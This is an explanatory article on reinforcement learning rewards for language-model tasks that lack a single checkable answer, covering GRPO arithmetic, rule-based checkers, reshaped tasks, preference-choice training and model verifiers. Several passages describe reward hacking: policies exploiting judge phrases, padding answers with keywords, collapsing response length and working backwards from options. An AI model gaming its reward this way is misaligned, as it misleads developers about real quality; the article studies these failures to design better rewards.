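# Reinforcement learning rewards for tasks without a single checkable answer

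## How reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works, and where it stops

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models apply it near the end of training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on answers it produces itself. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, because it determines the probability of each answer to a given prompt.

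In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer to determine the reward. For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, a few lines of code can compare the model's final number with the answer key. For a programming exercise, a computer can run the submitted code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. A summary, a short story or a piece of advice has no answer key, so the reward has to come from another source.

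### One step of training

In each training step, the policy samples several answers to each prompt, often eight or sixteen. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A verifier, meaning whatever decides during training whether an answer or one part of it is right, gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. The next step uses new prompts and the updated policy. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question.

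DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced and which has since become the usual choice. GRPO turns rewards into advantages. An answer's advantage is the distance of its reward above or below the average of its group, measured in standard deviations. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

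A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the policy gives four answers to one problem and the verifier returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. A right answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, which makes the four advantages +1, −1, −1, +1. The update pushes up the probability of every word in the two right answers and pushes down the probability of every word in the two wrong ones. Other patterns of reward give other advantages:

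| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | none |

(The standard deviation here divides by the number of answers. Software that divides by one fewer gives ±0.87 in the top row, a difference of scale only.)

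A rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one, as the second row shows. An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group, so rewards of 10, 0, 0, 10 would produce the same advantages as the top row. For the same reason, a tiny difference between two scores can produce a large advantage. This is harmless when answers are marked right or wrong, but less so when a judge model gives fractional scores.

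When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the prompt contributes no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update from one prompt scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G answers are right. The update is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, so a useful training problem is one that the current policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. On a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems with known success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong and so produce no update.

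To discourage large changes to the policy, GRPO also limits the credit for changing an answer's probability beyond a set range in one update, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, has similar restraints but needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

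### From learned reward models to a program's check

This arithmetic is the same whatever produces the reward. Before RLVR, the standard source was a second model, trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to predict how good an answer is, then train the policy to score well on those predictions. RLHF suits any task on which people can state a preference, including politeness and tone, for which nobody could write down one correct response. But the reward model only approximates those preferences, and a policy that trains against it for long enough can drift towards answers that exploit its faults. This is one reason RLHF, too, penalizes drift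 from the starting model.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models. It kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and none otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from two collections of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with constraints that code can test. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the smaller of two models rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding a reward model's scores to the check produced worse GSM8K results than the check alone and made the other results noisier. *Tulu 3* presents RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods, so what was new was partly the name and partly the use of the check as one stage of a general training recipe.

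DeepSeek provided evidence for this at a much larger scale in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a model trained without the stage of imitating example answers. Its reward gave equal weight to accuracy, checked against an answer key or a set of tests, and format, meaning whether the model placed its reasoning between the required markers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

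*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned reward models in this training. DeepSeek had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large runs, where the reward rises during training but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Retraining the reward model to keep pace would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the whole process.

The same paper reports that this choice left R1-Zero weak at writing and open-domain questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back learned reward models for general requests, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that more training against them could lead to reward hacking. On ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to user requests, reinforcement learning focused on reasoning lowered the score of an intermediate version of R1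 from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage, which mixed in general requests and the learned rewards, raised a later version's score from 75.6 to 92.3. Part of that gain is suspect because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's own prompt format to collect the preferences that trained the reward model, so the reward model and the benchmark's judge may simply have preferred similar answers. Still, checkable rewards alone had not raised the score. DeepSeek named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and called scaling pure reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

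### Where a program's check stops

Checkable rewards are obviously hard to apply to writing, but they are also hard to apply to many problems in subjects that have right answers. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted how many real exam problems had a reference answer (a trusted answer supplied with the prompt) that a simple rule could verify, meaning a single number or expression. The share was 60.3% in mathematics and 45.4% among problems from many domains, including medicine, law, economics and engineering.

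These are shares of examination questions, and examiners choose questions that have objective answers, so the share is presumably much lower across everything that people ask of a language model. The figures also describe the form of the answer, not how often a rule would grade it correctly. They do show how unrepresentative the usual training problems are. Reference answers in the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, the two collections used in *Tulu 3*, average 1 and 1.3 words. In the school mathematics that Su and colleagues gathered from Chinese educational websites, they average 34 words at elementary level and 54 at high-school level.

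Applying a rule anyway can reduce accuracy. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), the later conference version of this work, Su, Yu and colleagues trained policies on increasing amounts of multi-subject data with a rule that required an exact match. Accuracy fell from 26.2% with 20,000 training examples to 16.9% with 100,000, and the team switched to a trained verifier model.

Answers that a rule cannot check can be divided into three kinds: short answers that can be worded in many ways, long answers that have a reference, and answers that have no reference.

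A psychology question in Su and colleagues' data asks how to classify an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments, and the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". The answer "guiding pupils to know themselves better" is arguably correct, but a program that compares strings will mark it wrong. Mathematics has a milder form of the same problem, since 1/2 and 0.5 are different strings for the same number. Software can convert simple cases like these, but it copes less well with equations, matrices and piecewise functions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) found a widely used rule-based checker surprisingly fragile on such answers.

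The high-school mathematics answers are an example of long answers with a reference. They mix results with reasoning and often cover several sub-questions without a fixed layout. A student or a policy might get two of three sub-questions right, or reach the same result by a different method. A grader has to read both the answer and the reference to compare them, and may well find that they only partly match.

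A reference answer is little use for grading a short story, because a new story should not have to match another writer's story on the same theme. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the true objective in creative writing and summarization as a hidden quality function of prompt and answer, for which no verifier exists. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that open-ended requests have many valid answers, each of which may satisfy only some aspects of the request. For example, one summary of an article might be complete but clumsy, while another is graceful but omits the main finding. A single right-or-wrong mark would discard the information about these strengths and weaknesses that the policy needs to improve.

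The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. For example, someone can always write an exemplary summary to use as a reference, but scoring other summaries by their closeness to it would measure resemblance more than quality.

### Errors, precision and coverage

Any replacement for an exact check will sometimes reward a bad answer (a false positive) or withhold a reward from a good one (a false negative). The group in the GRPO table whose correct rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 shows how each error affects a single training step. If the verifier wrongly accepts the second answer, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 1. Training then reinforces that wrong answer as strongly as the two right ones and discourages the remaining wrong answer more strongly than before. If the verifier instead wrongly rejects the fourth answer, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, and training discourages a right answer along with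 the two wrong ones.

Programs that check answers can reject correct ones and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which rule-based checkers for mathematics were right at least 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but recognized only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they recognized only 35% to 58%. Software tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems.

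It also matters whether the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern. A random error depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is right, so the policy cannot learn to cause it. An exploitable error is a false positive triggered by a feature the policy can learn to produce, such as a stock opening phrase that a judge model rewards. GRPO reinforces whatever earns reward, so an answer that earns it with such a phrase is reinforced as much as one that earns it by being right.

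Reward precision and coverage describe a reward as a whole. Precision is how closely the reward follows the quality it is meant to measure. Coverage is the share of tasks and domains for which a reward can be computed. Su and colleagues' percentages are in effect estimates of the coverage of simple rules on examination questions.

A check can be free of errors and still have low reward precision. Multiple-choice questions are the clearest case, because a program can check the chosen letter without error. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice mathematics and engineering questions whose answers were mathematical objects. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. They acknowledge that some drop was expected, since producing an answer is harder than picking one. But on one problem they examined, Qwen had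 worked backwards from the options, and it made false assumptions when the options were removed. A reward based only on the correct letter would not distinguish working backwards from deriving the answer.

Developers have tried four ways to extend training to tasks that a simple rule can't check. The first is to reshape the task so that a program can still check it. The second, where a reference answer exists, is to have a model check whether the policy's answer matches it. The third is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and have a judge (a language model that scores or compares answers) mark each criterion as met or not. The fourth is to have a judge or a reward model assess the answer as a whole, either alone or against other answers. As a rough rule, the later methods cover more tasks, but their rewards are harder to trust.

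Researchers disagree about how much harder this is, how inconsistent judges are when they score the same answer twice, and how much random error training can tolerate. Some of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others find that noisy data ruins the result. It is also unclear when a policy starts to exploit its judge, and whether covering more domains is worth a less exact reward in each.

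## Reshaping tasks so that a program can still check them

A program that compares an answer with a stored label works the same way throughout training and takes almost no computation. A policy cannot raise its score by sounding confident or writing more, as it may with a learned reward model. *From RLVR to RLSVR* lists three drawbacks of having a model estimate quality: the model's biases enter the reward, the policy cannot improve beyond what the model can recognize, and every answer needs extra computation. Developers can instead keep the program and change the task so that the program can check the answers.

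Language model pretraining is a precedent for this approach. Developers hide part of a text, train the model to predict it, and use the hidden part as the label, so nobody has to label the corpus. Although few people want a model that fills gaps in text, learning to do this teaches it abilities that carry over to other tasks.

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) applied this idea to text that no program can grade: Olympiad proofs from a mathematics forum, textbook answers several paragraphs long, and programming problems without tests. For each text, GPT-5 removed a run of important reasoning steps and wrote incorrect alternatives in a similar style. The policy chooses the missing passage from nine options, and a program checks the choice. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, made more than 700,000 tasks this way.

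They then used the tasks to train a small model that had stopped improving. Only about 25% of its old training problems still produced the mixture of right and wrong answers that GRPO needs to learn, compared with about 70% of the new tasks. After another 1,100 GPU-hours, the model trained with the new tasks had gained 2.71 points in mathematics, 2.12 in coding and 3.48 in science, against 0.63, 0.95 and 0.13 with the old problems alone. The science score comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, so part of that gain may be practice with the format. Such practice is less likely to explain the gains in mathematics and coding, where the tests aren't multiple-choice.

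Lu and colleagues also tried an open version of the exercise, in which the policy writes the missing passage and a judge compares it with the original. The policy failed every attempt on over 83% of the mathematics problems, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the problem from the beginning.

The program's check is exact, but GPT-5 chose the gap and wrote the options. If an option it wrote as wrong also fits the gap, the check will reject a reasonable choice every time. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) uses a similar method and has a program confirm that the hidden passage occurs in the source text. That check does not cover the eight wrong options, which a language model writes. One may therefore object that any method of this kind only moves errors from the check into the labels, the filters or the substitute task. One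 may also object that choosing a good passage is a different skill from writing one.

### Nemotron-CrossThink: templates, filters and a strict reward

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) made an earlier, simpler attempt in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, for questions with short answers. They gathered 588,645 questions, about a third of them mathematical and the rest from science, law, economics, the humanities and other subjects.

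Akter and colleagues put the general questions into two templates, a multiple-choice one that lists the options and an open-ended one that omits them. Deleting the options usually turns a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one. They discarded questions that make no sense without the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

A filter then removed items that a simple rule could not grade. These were multiple-choice items whose stated answer was missing from the options, open-ended items with answers longer than ten words, and mathematics problems with no answer. The ten-word limit excludes many questions. The school mathematics answers that Su and colleagues collected, for example, are far longer on average.

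During training, the policy writes its reasoning between two markers and puts its final answer in a box. The reward is

R = R_acc ∧ R_format

which is 1 if the boxed answer equals the reference and the layout is correct, and 0 otherwise. A right answer in the wrong layout therefore earns nothing.

The program compares answers with the labels exactly, but the labels are less certain. Almost half of the general questions came from language models, and those that the models wrote from scratch had no known answer. Akter and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve each of these several times and used the majority answer as the label. If R1 consistently makes the same mistake on a question, its wrong answer becomes the label and the program rewards answers that match it.

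#### What the template studies found

Akter and colleagues ran two studies of the templates with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one, they made every question open-ended. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 56.87%, compared with 55.66% for the original mixture of formats. They attribute the gain to open-ended questions being much harder to answer correctly by guessing. With four options, a policy that guesses blindly picks the right letter a quarter of the time, so a group of eight guesses contains two right answers on average. If exactly two are right, each gets an advantage of +1.73, and training reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the correct guess.

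The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The score on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, rose from 60% to 65%. That increase amounts to two more problems solved, and it accounts for more than half of the average gain. Scores on three of the seven benchmarks fell slightly.

In the other study, which used only the general questions, the policy answered multiple-choice items either with the letter alone or with the letter and the option's text. Letters alone scored 54.50%, and letters with text scored 53.30%. The gain from using letters alone came entirely from the non-mathematical benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 49.18% to 50.95%. In mathematics, it fell slightly from 63.60% to 63.35%. The lower overall score with text is probably due to exact string matching. If the reference is "(A) Sky is blue" and the policy writes "(A) the sky is generally blue most times",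 it earns no reward even though it chose the right option. This is much less likely to happen when the policy gives only the letter. Akter and colleagues give this example, acknowledge that exact matching "can be brittle for open-ended responses", and suggest a looser comparison or a judge model for later work.

#### Mixing subjects

The string comparison also affects the paper's larger claim, which is that training on many subjects makes a better reasoner than training on mathematics alone. Akter and colleagues trained the same model on several blends of their data:

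| Training data | Five non-mathematical benchmarks | Two mathematical benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.99 | 44.15 | 44.75 |
| Mathematics only | 51.23 | 74.30 | 57.82 |
| General questions only | 49.18 | 63.60 | 53.30 |
| In proportion to dataset size | 50.52 | 68.50 | 55.66 |
| Two parts mathematics, one part general | 51.75 | 72.65 | 57.72 |
| Two parts general, one part mathematics | 52.84 | 71.30 | 58.12 |
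| Two parts multiple-choice, one part open | 52.04 | 69.00 | 56.89 |
| Two parts open, one part multiple-choice | 52.31 | 70.45 | 57.49 |
| Weighted by each dataset's own results | 51.63 | 70.25 | 56.95 |

The best average score came from training on two parts general data to one part mathematics. Akter and colleagues report a gain of 1.61 points over training on mathematics alone, but that figure covers only the five non-mathematical benchmarks. Over all seven benchmarks the gain is only 0.30 points, because the model trained on mathematics alone did better on AMC23. Another advantage of the mixed model was that its correct answers were 28% shorter on average.

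Training on general questions alone gave worse results than training on mathematics alone, even on the non-mathematical benchmarks, mostly because of the way the program compared strings. That run used the format with letters and text. With letters alone, the same blend reached 50.95% on those benchmarks, 0.28 points behind mathematics. The original result is therefore weak evidence for Akter and colleagues' inference that a model needs mathematics in the mixture to do its best on general reasoning.

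### Guessing, elimination and better wrong options

The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two Chinese reasoning models, also dropped multiple-choice questions or rewrote them as open ones. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue that this throws away something useful, namely wrong options that an expert designed to catch particular misconceptions. They model the probability that flawed reasoning still ends on the right option as

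(1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The term s stands for the model's tendency to prefer the right option for bad reasons, for instance because the others are obviously silly. Take λ = 0.5, s = 0.8 and four options, numbers chosen only for illustration. The probability is 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.525. Raising the number of options to ten lowers it to 0.45. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones more tempting, so that s falls to 0.3, lowers it to 0.275.

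The two parts of the formula also cause different problems. Lucky guesses are close to random error, but a policy can exploit elimination by getting better at spotting silly options without learning any more of the subject. Lu and colleagues saw this in their tasks, where a model given only three options tended to look for flaws in the wrong passages instead of working out the missing steps.

Guo and colleagues tested how tempting wrong options affect training. They cut questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, down to the correct answer and one wrong option, either the one the model chose least often or the one it chose most often. They trained models on these questions and tested them on questions with ten options. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.36% after training with the least-chosen wrong options and 53.22% with the most-chosen ones. Qwen2-7B scored 39.87% and 46.98%,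 respectively. Random guessing would earn the reward half the time in either case, so it cannot explain the difference.

They also found that models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.61% on ten-option questions after training on ten options, but 52.44% after training on two with a randomly chosen wrong option. The model had evidently learned something about the format as well as the subject. These experiments weaken the case against multiple choice, though they only compare different sets of options and don't test multiple choice against open questions.

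### Choosing the better of two long answers

Many datasets for stories and other open-ended tasks record which of two responses to a prompt a person or model preferred. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) turned about 20,000 such records into multiple-choice questions. The policy reads the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B. A program gives a reward of 1 if the letter matches the preferred response.

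The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, found that this training improved the policy's reasoning on open-ended tasks but made its responses collapse to a very short length. This is not surprising, since the policy can earn the whole reward with one letter after its reasoning, and nothing encourages it to keep writing at length. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a reward model back in. Their full objective is

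J(θ) = E[V(a, a\*)] + α · E[R(y | x)]

V(a, a\*) is 1 when the policy's choice a matches the label a\*, and 0 otherwise. R(y | x) is the reward model's score for the policy's own response y to the prompt x. The weight α is 0.1, and the reward-model term uses a 5% sample of a prompt collection.

They compared this with ordinary training on a reward model, using the same number of samples and the same computing budget. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following:

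| Starting model | Reward model only | Choosing, plus a small reward-model term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, different prompts | 37.47 | 40.76 | 3.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, same prompts | 33.85 | 35.60 | 1.75 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, different prompts | 28.99 | 31.29 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, different prompts | 37.92 | 38.42 | 0.50 |

The headline gain of 3.29 points comes from comparing policies trained on largely different prompts. When the prompts are the same, the gain roughly halves, and it nearly disappears for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only one of the three models that did not already produce long reasoning. The averages also mix scores on different scales, from marks out of ten to percentages. Nearly three-quarters of the 3.29 points come from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Creative Writing V3, two benchmarks that use language models as judges.

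Errors in the labels can easily go undetected, because the program reliably checks whether the policy picked the preferred response but not whether the preference was sound. If the people or models that labeled a dataset tended to prefer longer responses, the policy would learn to pick longer responses, and the program would mark those choices correct.

Zhang and colleagues partly answer the objection that choosing a response is different from writing one. They trained another copy of the 14B model on the same preference pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its score rose only from 32.66 to 33.77, so exposure to the preferences alone does not explain the result. But this copy was trained without the reward-model term, the only part of the new method in which the policy practises writing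 full responses. A fairer test would be to train a copy on that small term alone. For now, the best evidence is the collapse in length, which suggests that learning to choose does not by itself keep a policy writing well.

### Checking keywords and style by program

In *FROM VERIFIABLE DOT TO REWARD CHAIN*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the policy write a full response and use programs to check parts of it. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes reference answers to each prompt, lists the key points that a response should cover, and picks short keywords for each point from the references, which make up about 15% of a reference. It also writes three to six short Python functions that test style, such as whether the length is about right or whether the response uses headings and lists, and gives each function a weight.

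During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's response and compares their order with the order in the reference. For M key points, the content reward is

r_c = (1/M) Σ LCS(K_ref, K_ans) / max(|K_ref|, |K_ans|)

K_ref and K_ans are the sequences of keywords found in the reference and in the response, including repeats. LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of keywords that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If there are several references, the program takes the best match for each key point. The final reward is the average of the content reward and the weighted style score.

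One test question asks whether the Facebook corporation changed its name. Suppose the keywords for one key point are "Facebook", "Meta" and "2021", in that order. A response with only "Meta" and then "2021" scores 2/3. A response that contains all three in order but repeats "Meta" six times has eight keywords, of which three match, so it scores 3/8. Padding lowers the score because the number of matches is divided by the length of the longer sequence.

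This detail was essential. When Jiang and colleagues counted only the share of keywords present, the policy learned to write very long responses to include as many keywords as possible. Its average on five open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward. Both versions of the check were fixed programs, so checking with a program does not prevent reward hacking if the policy can easily produce what the program counts without writing a good response.

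With the full method and 10,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.1 on these benchmarks, against 28.8 when trained with a strong reward model. Training it to imitate reference answers gave 26.7 with the same prompts and 30.5 with ten times as many. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.8, against 37.3 with the reward model. The method lengthened each training step by 0.71%, compared with 8.28% for the reward model, and preparing the references and checks cost about $21. The method also combined well with ordinary RLVR. A model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 open-ended prompts scored 51.9 in mathematics, the same as a model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems. On the open-ended benchmarks, it scored 30.7, against 22.6 for the model trained only on mathematics.

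The policy writes whole responses, so the objection about choosing does not apply. The worry about displaced errors still applies, because GPT-4o-mini supplies the references, keywords and style tests. Jiang and colleagues filtered out prompts whose reference scored below 0.7 on both content and style. This filter catches checks that a good answer would fail, but it doesn't detect when a bad answer would pass. For example, "Facebook did not become Meta in 2021" contains the three keywords in the right order, so it would get full marks for that key point.

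The benchmarks may also favour the method, because four of the five are graded at least partly by GPT-4.1-mini, which may be biased towards answers like those of the related model GPT-4o-mini. Such a bias could not explain the lead over imitation, which trained directly on GPT-4o-mini's answers. It could explain some of the lead over the reward model, although the method also led by 37.7 to 32.8 on IFEval, which is graded by programs. A more serious limitation is that the method needs a reference whose keywords a good response should share, so it suits factual questions and advice better than stories.

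### A game with a hidden fact

*From RLVR to RLSVR* describes a way to train on stories and summaries without reference answers. In the general method, reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), a program chooses a hidden fact, builds a task around it, and later checks guesses about the fact against its own record. The tested version, SpyRL, resembles the party game Who Is the Spy?

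Five players, all language models in training, each write a summary of the same report. Four of them, the civilians, see the whole report. The fifth, the spy, sees a copy with a continuous 20% of the text masked. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is. The program assigned the roles, so it can check each vote and give the voter a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

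The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If the spy gets m_u votes and the n_c civilians get m̄_c votes on average, then

spy's reward = −β(m_u − m̄_c)

civilian j's reward = (β/n_c)(m_u − m̄_c) − λ(m_j − m̄_c)

where m_j is the number of votes for civilian j, and β and λ set the strength of the two kinds of competition. Let both equal 1, and suppose the spy gets three votes and two of the civilians get one each. The civilians' average is 0.5, so the spy receives −2.5. The two civilians under suspicion receive 0.125 each and the other two 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero. A civilian gains when the spy stands out, and loses by looking more like a spy than the other civilians do.

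The spy's role is harder, so the algorithm subtracts each role's running average reward before it updates the policy. It also alternates between training voting and training writing, and switches to writing once the voters are reliable.

After this training, GPT-4o rated Qwen3-4B's summaries above the untrained model's in 73.9% of comparisons, averaged over five datasets. For stories written to prompts from WritingPrompts, the figure was 81.3%. Ten doctoral students also ranked anonymous responses to 400 writing prompts. They placed the trained model above the untrained one 80% of the time on WritingPrompts and 85% on WritingBench, a second set of writing tasks. These gains are large, and the human ranking makes it unlikely that they reflect only GPT-4o's preferences.

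Unlike Baidu's policy, the players practise the task that developers care about, and this seems to affect whether they improve at it. A model that played the game with mathematics problems became worse at stories, winning 40.9% of comparisons with the untrained model. One that played it with summaries became better at them, winning 59.1%.

However, the exact check applies only to the voters. A writer's reward depends on what the voters think of the writing, and is listed in the published algorithm as "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors", where the detectors are the voters. The voting instructions for stories are much like a rubric, with the model told to look for stories that are off the theme, shallow, poorly constructed or unoriginal. A civilian who sees the whole prompt but writes a dull story may well attract votes, and the program cannot correct them.

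So the game still contains a judge, but one that trains on a question with a known answer. When the researchers applied the game to mathematics, the full method raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from 68.2% to 79.5%. Accuracy reached only 72.3% when they froze the voters instead of training them, and it fell to 53.1% when they trained voters and writers at the same time. They attribute that drop to unreliable votes early in training, a problem that a reward from an answer key would not have had.

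Some evidence suggests that the votes follow quality. Over 100 games each of summaries and stories, writers who received more votes also ranked lower in GPT-4o's judgement. But the link holds only as long as missing information makes the writing worse in ways a reader can notice. It is easier to see why this would happen to a summary written from a report with a fifth missing than to a story written from a prompt with a gap.

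Against a policy trained on rubric scores from GPT-4o, SpyRL won 48.9% of comparisons on WritingPrompts and 48.2% on WritingBench. It did a little better on novelty and emotion and worse on coherence and consistency. It also avoided the expense of GPT-4o's scoring, on which the researchers spent roughly $900. The game thus produced a judge about as useful for training as a much stronger outside model, at least for these two kinds of writing prompt.

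## Scoring answers against a reference answer

Reshaping a task often means discarding questions, such as the ones with long answers that Akter and colleagues removed with a ten-word filter. If a question already has a trusted answer, developers can keep the question and its answer, and relax only how they compare a model's answer with the trusted one. Su and colleagues argue that checking an answer against a reference is usually easier than judging it without one. With a reference, a judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, instead of having to find the mistake in a solution. On this view, the main fault in the usual reward is that programs are bad at recognizing the same answer in different forms.

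### How often rules reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had language models answer 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics collections and used GPT-4o to label the answers as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then ran three common rule-based checkers on the answers from a strong reasoning model. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite come from these tests and a similar one on general-science questions. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 7% to 14% of the right ones in mathematics and about half in general science. One wrongly rejected answer was 45°, where the reference was π/4.

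Some of these errors come from the software's settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the reference. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures. The audit also found that one checker made the opposite mistake, though rarely, by accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

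In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected 226,000 that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models reviewed every one, and both judged 38.5% of them to be right. People checked 200 of the answers judged right and found that the models had made one mistake. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

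The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is consistent with the much lower error rates Huang and colleagues measured. Xu and colleagues generated about a million answers, so the checker rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones.

These errors do the most damage on hard problems, where a group may contain only one right answer. If the checker rejects that answer, the prompt contributes no update. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker found no right answer for 50% of the prompts, while the language models found none for 35%.

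### Asking a model whether two answers match

The most direct fix is to show a language model the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and ask whether the two answers match. Su and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-72B gave nearly the same verdicts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for college-level questions in many subjects. Two models can share a mistake, but GPT-4o also reached a kappa of 0.91 with human annotators on Huang and colleagues' general-science questions, so shared mistakes were probably uncommon on answers of this kind.

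Su and colleagues' verifier reads the last line of the policy's answer and outputs a single token, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no reward uses the token itself. Their soft reward uses the probability that the verifier assigned to it:

r = p(1) if the verifier outputs 1

r = 1 − p(0) if the verifier outputs 0

If the verifier outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the reward is 0.8. If it outputs 0 with probability 0.7, the reward is 0.3. A borderline answer can therefore earn part of the reward, such as "guiding pupils to know themselves better" when the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance".

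Running a 72-billion-parameter verifier on every answer takes a lot of compute, but a smaller one did worse without special training. A policy reached 62.7% in mathematics with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, compared with 58.8% with the 7-billion-parameter version. To train a small verifier, Su and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with the large model as verifier, then fine-tuned the small model to reproduce the large model's verdicts on all 160,000 answers. The policy was changing as it trained, so its answers included some of the odd formats that occur in practice.

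The table gives the resulting accuracy on the multi-subject test for three training algorithms that are alternatives to GRPO:

| Source of the reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, yes or no | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| 72B verifier, yes or no | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B verifier, soft | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| Trained 7B verifier, yes or no | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| Trained 7B verifier, soft | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

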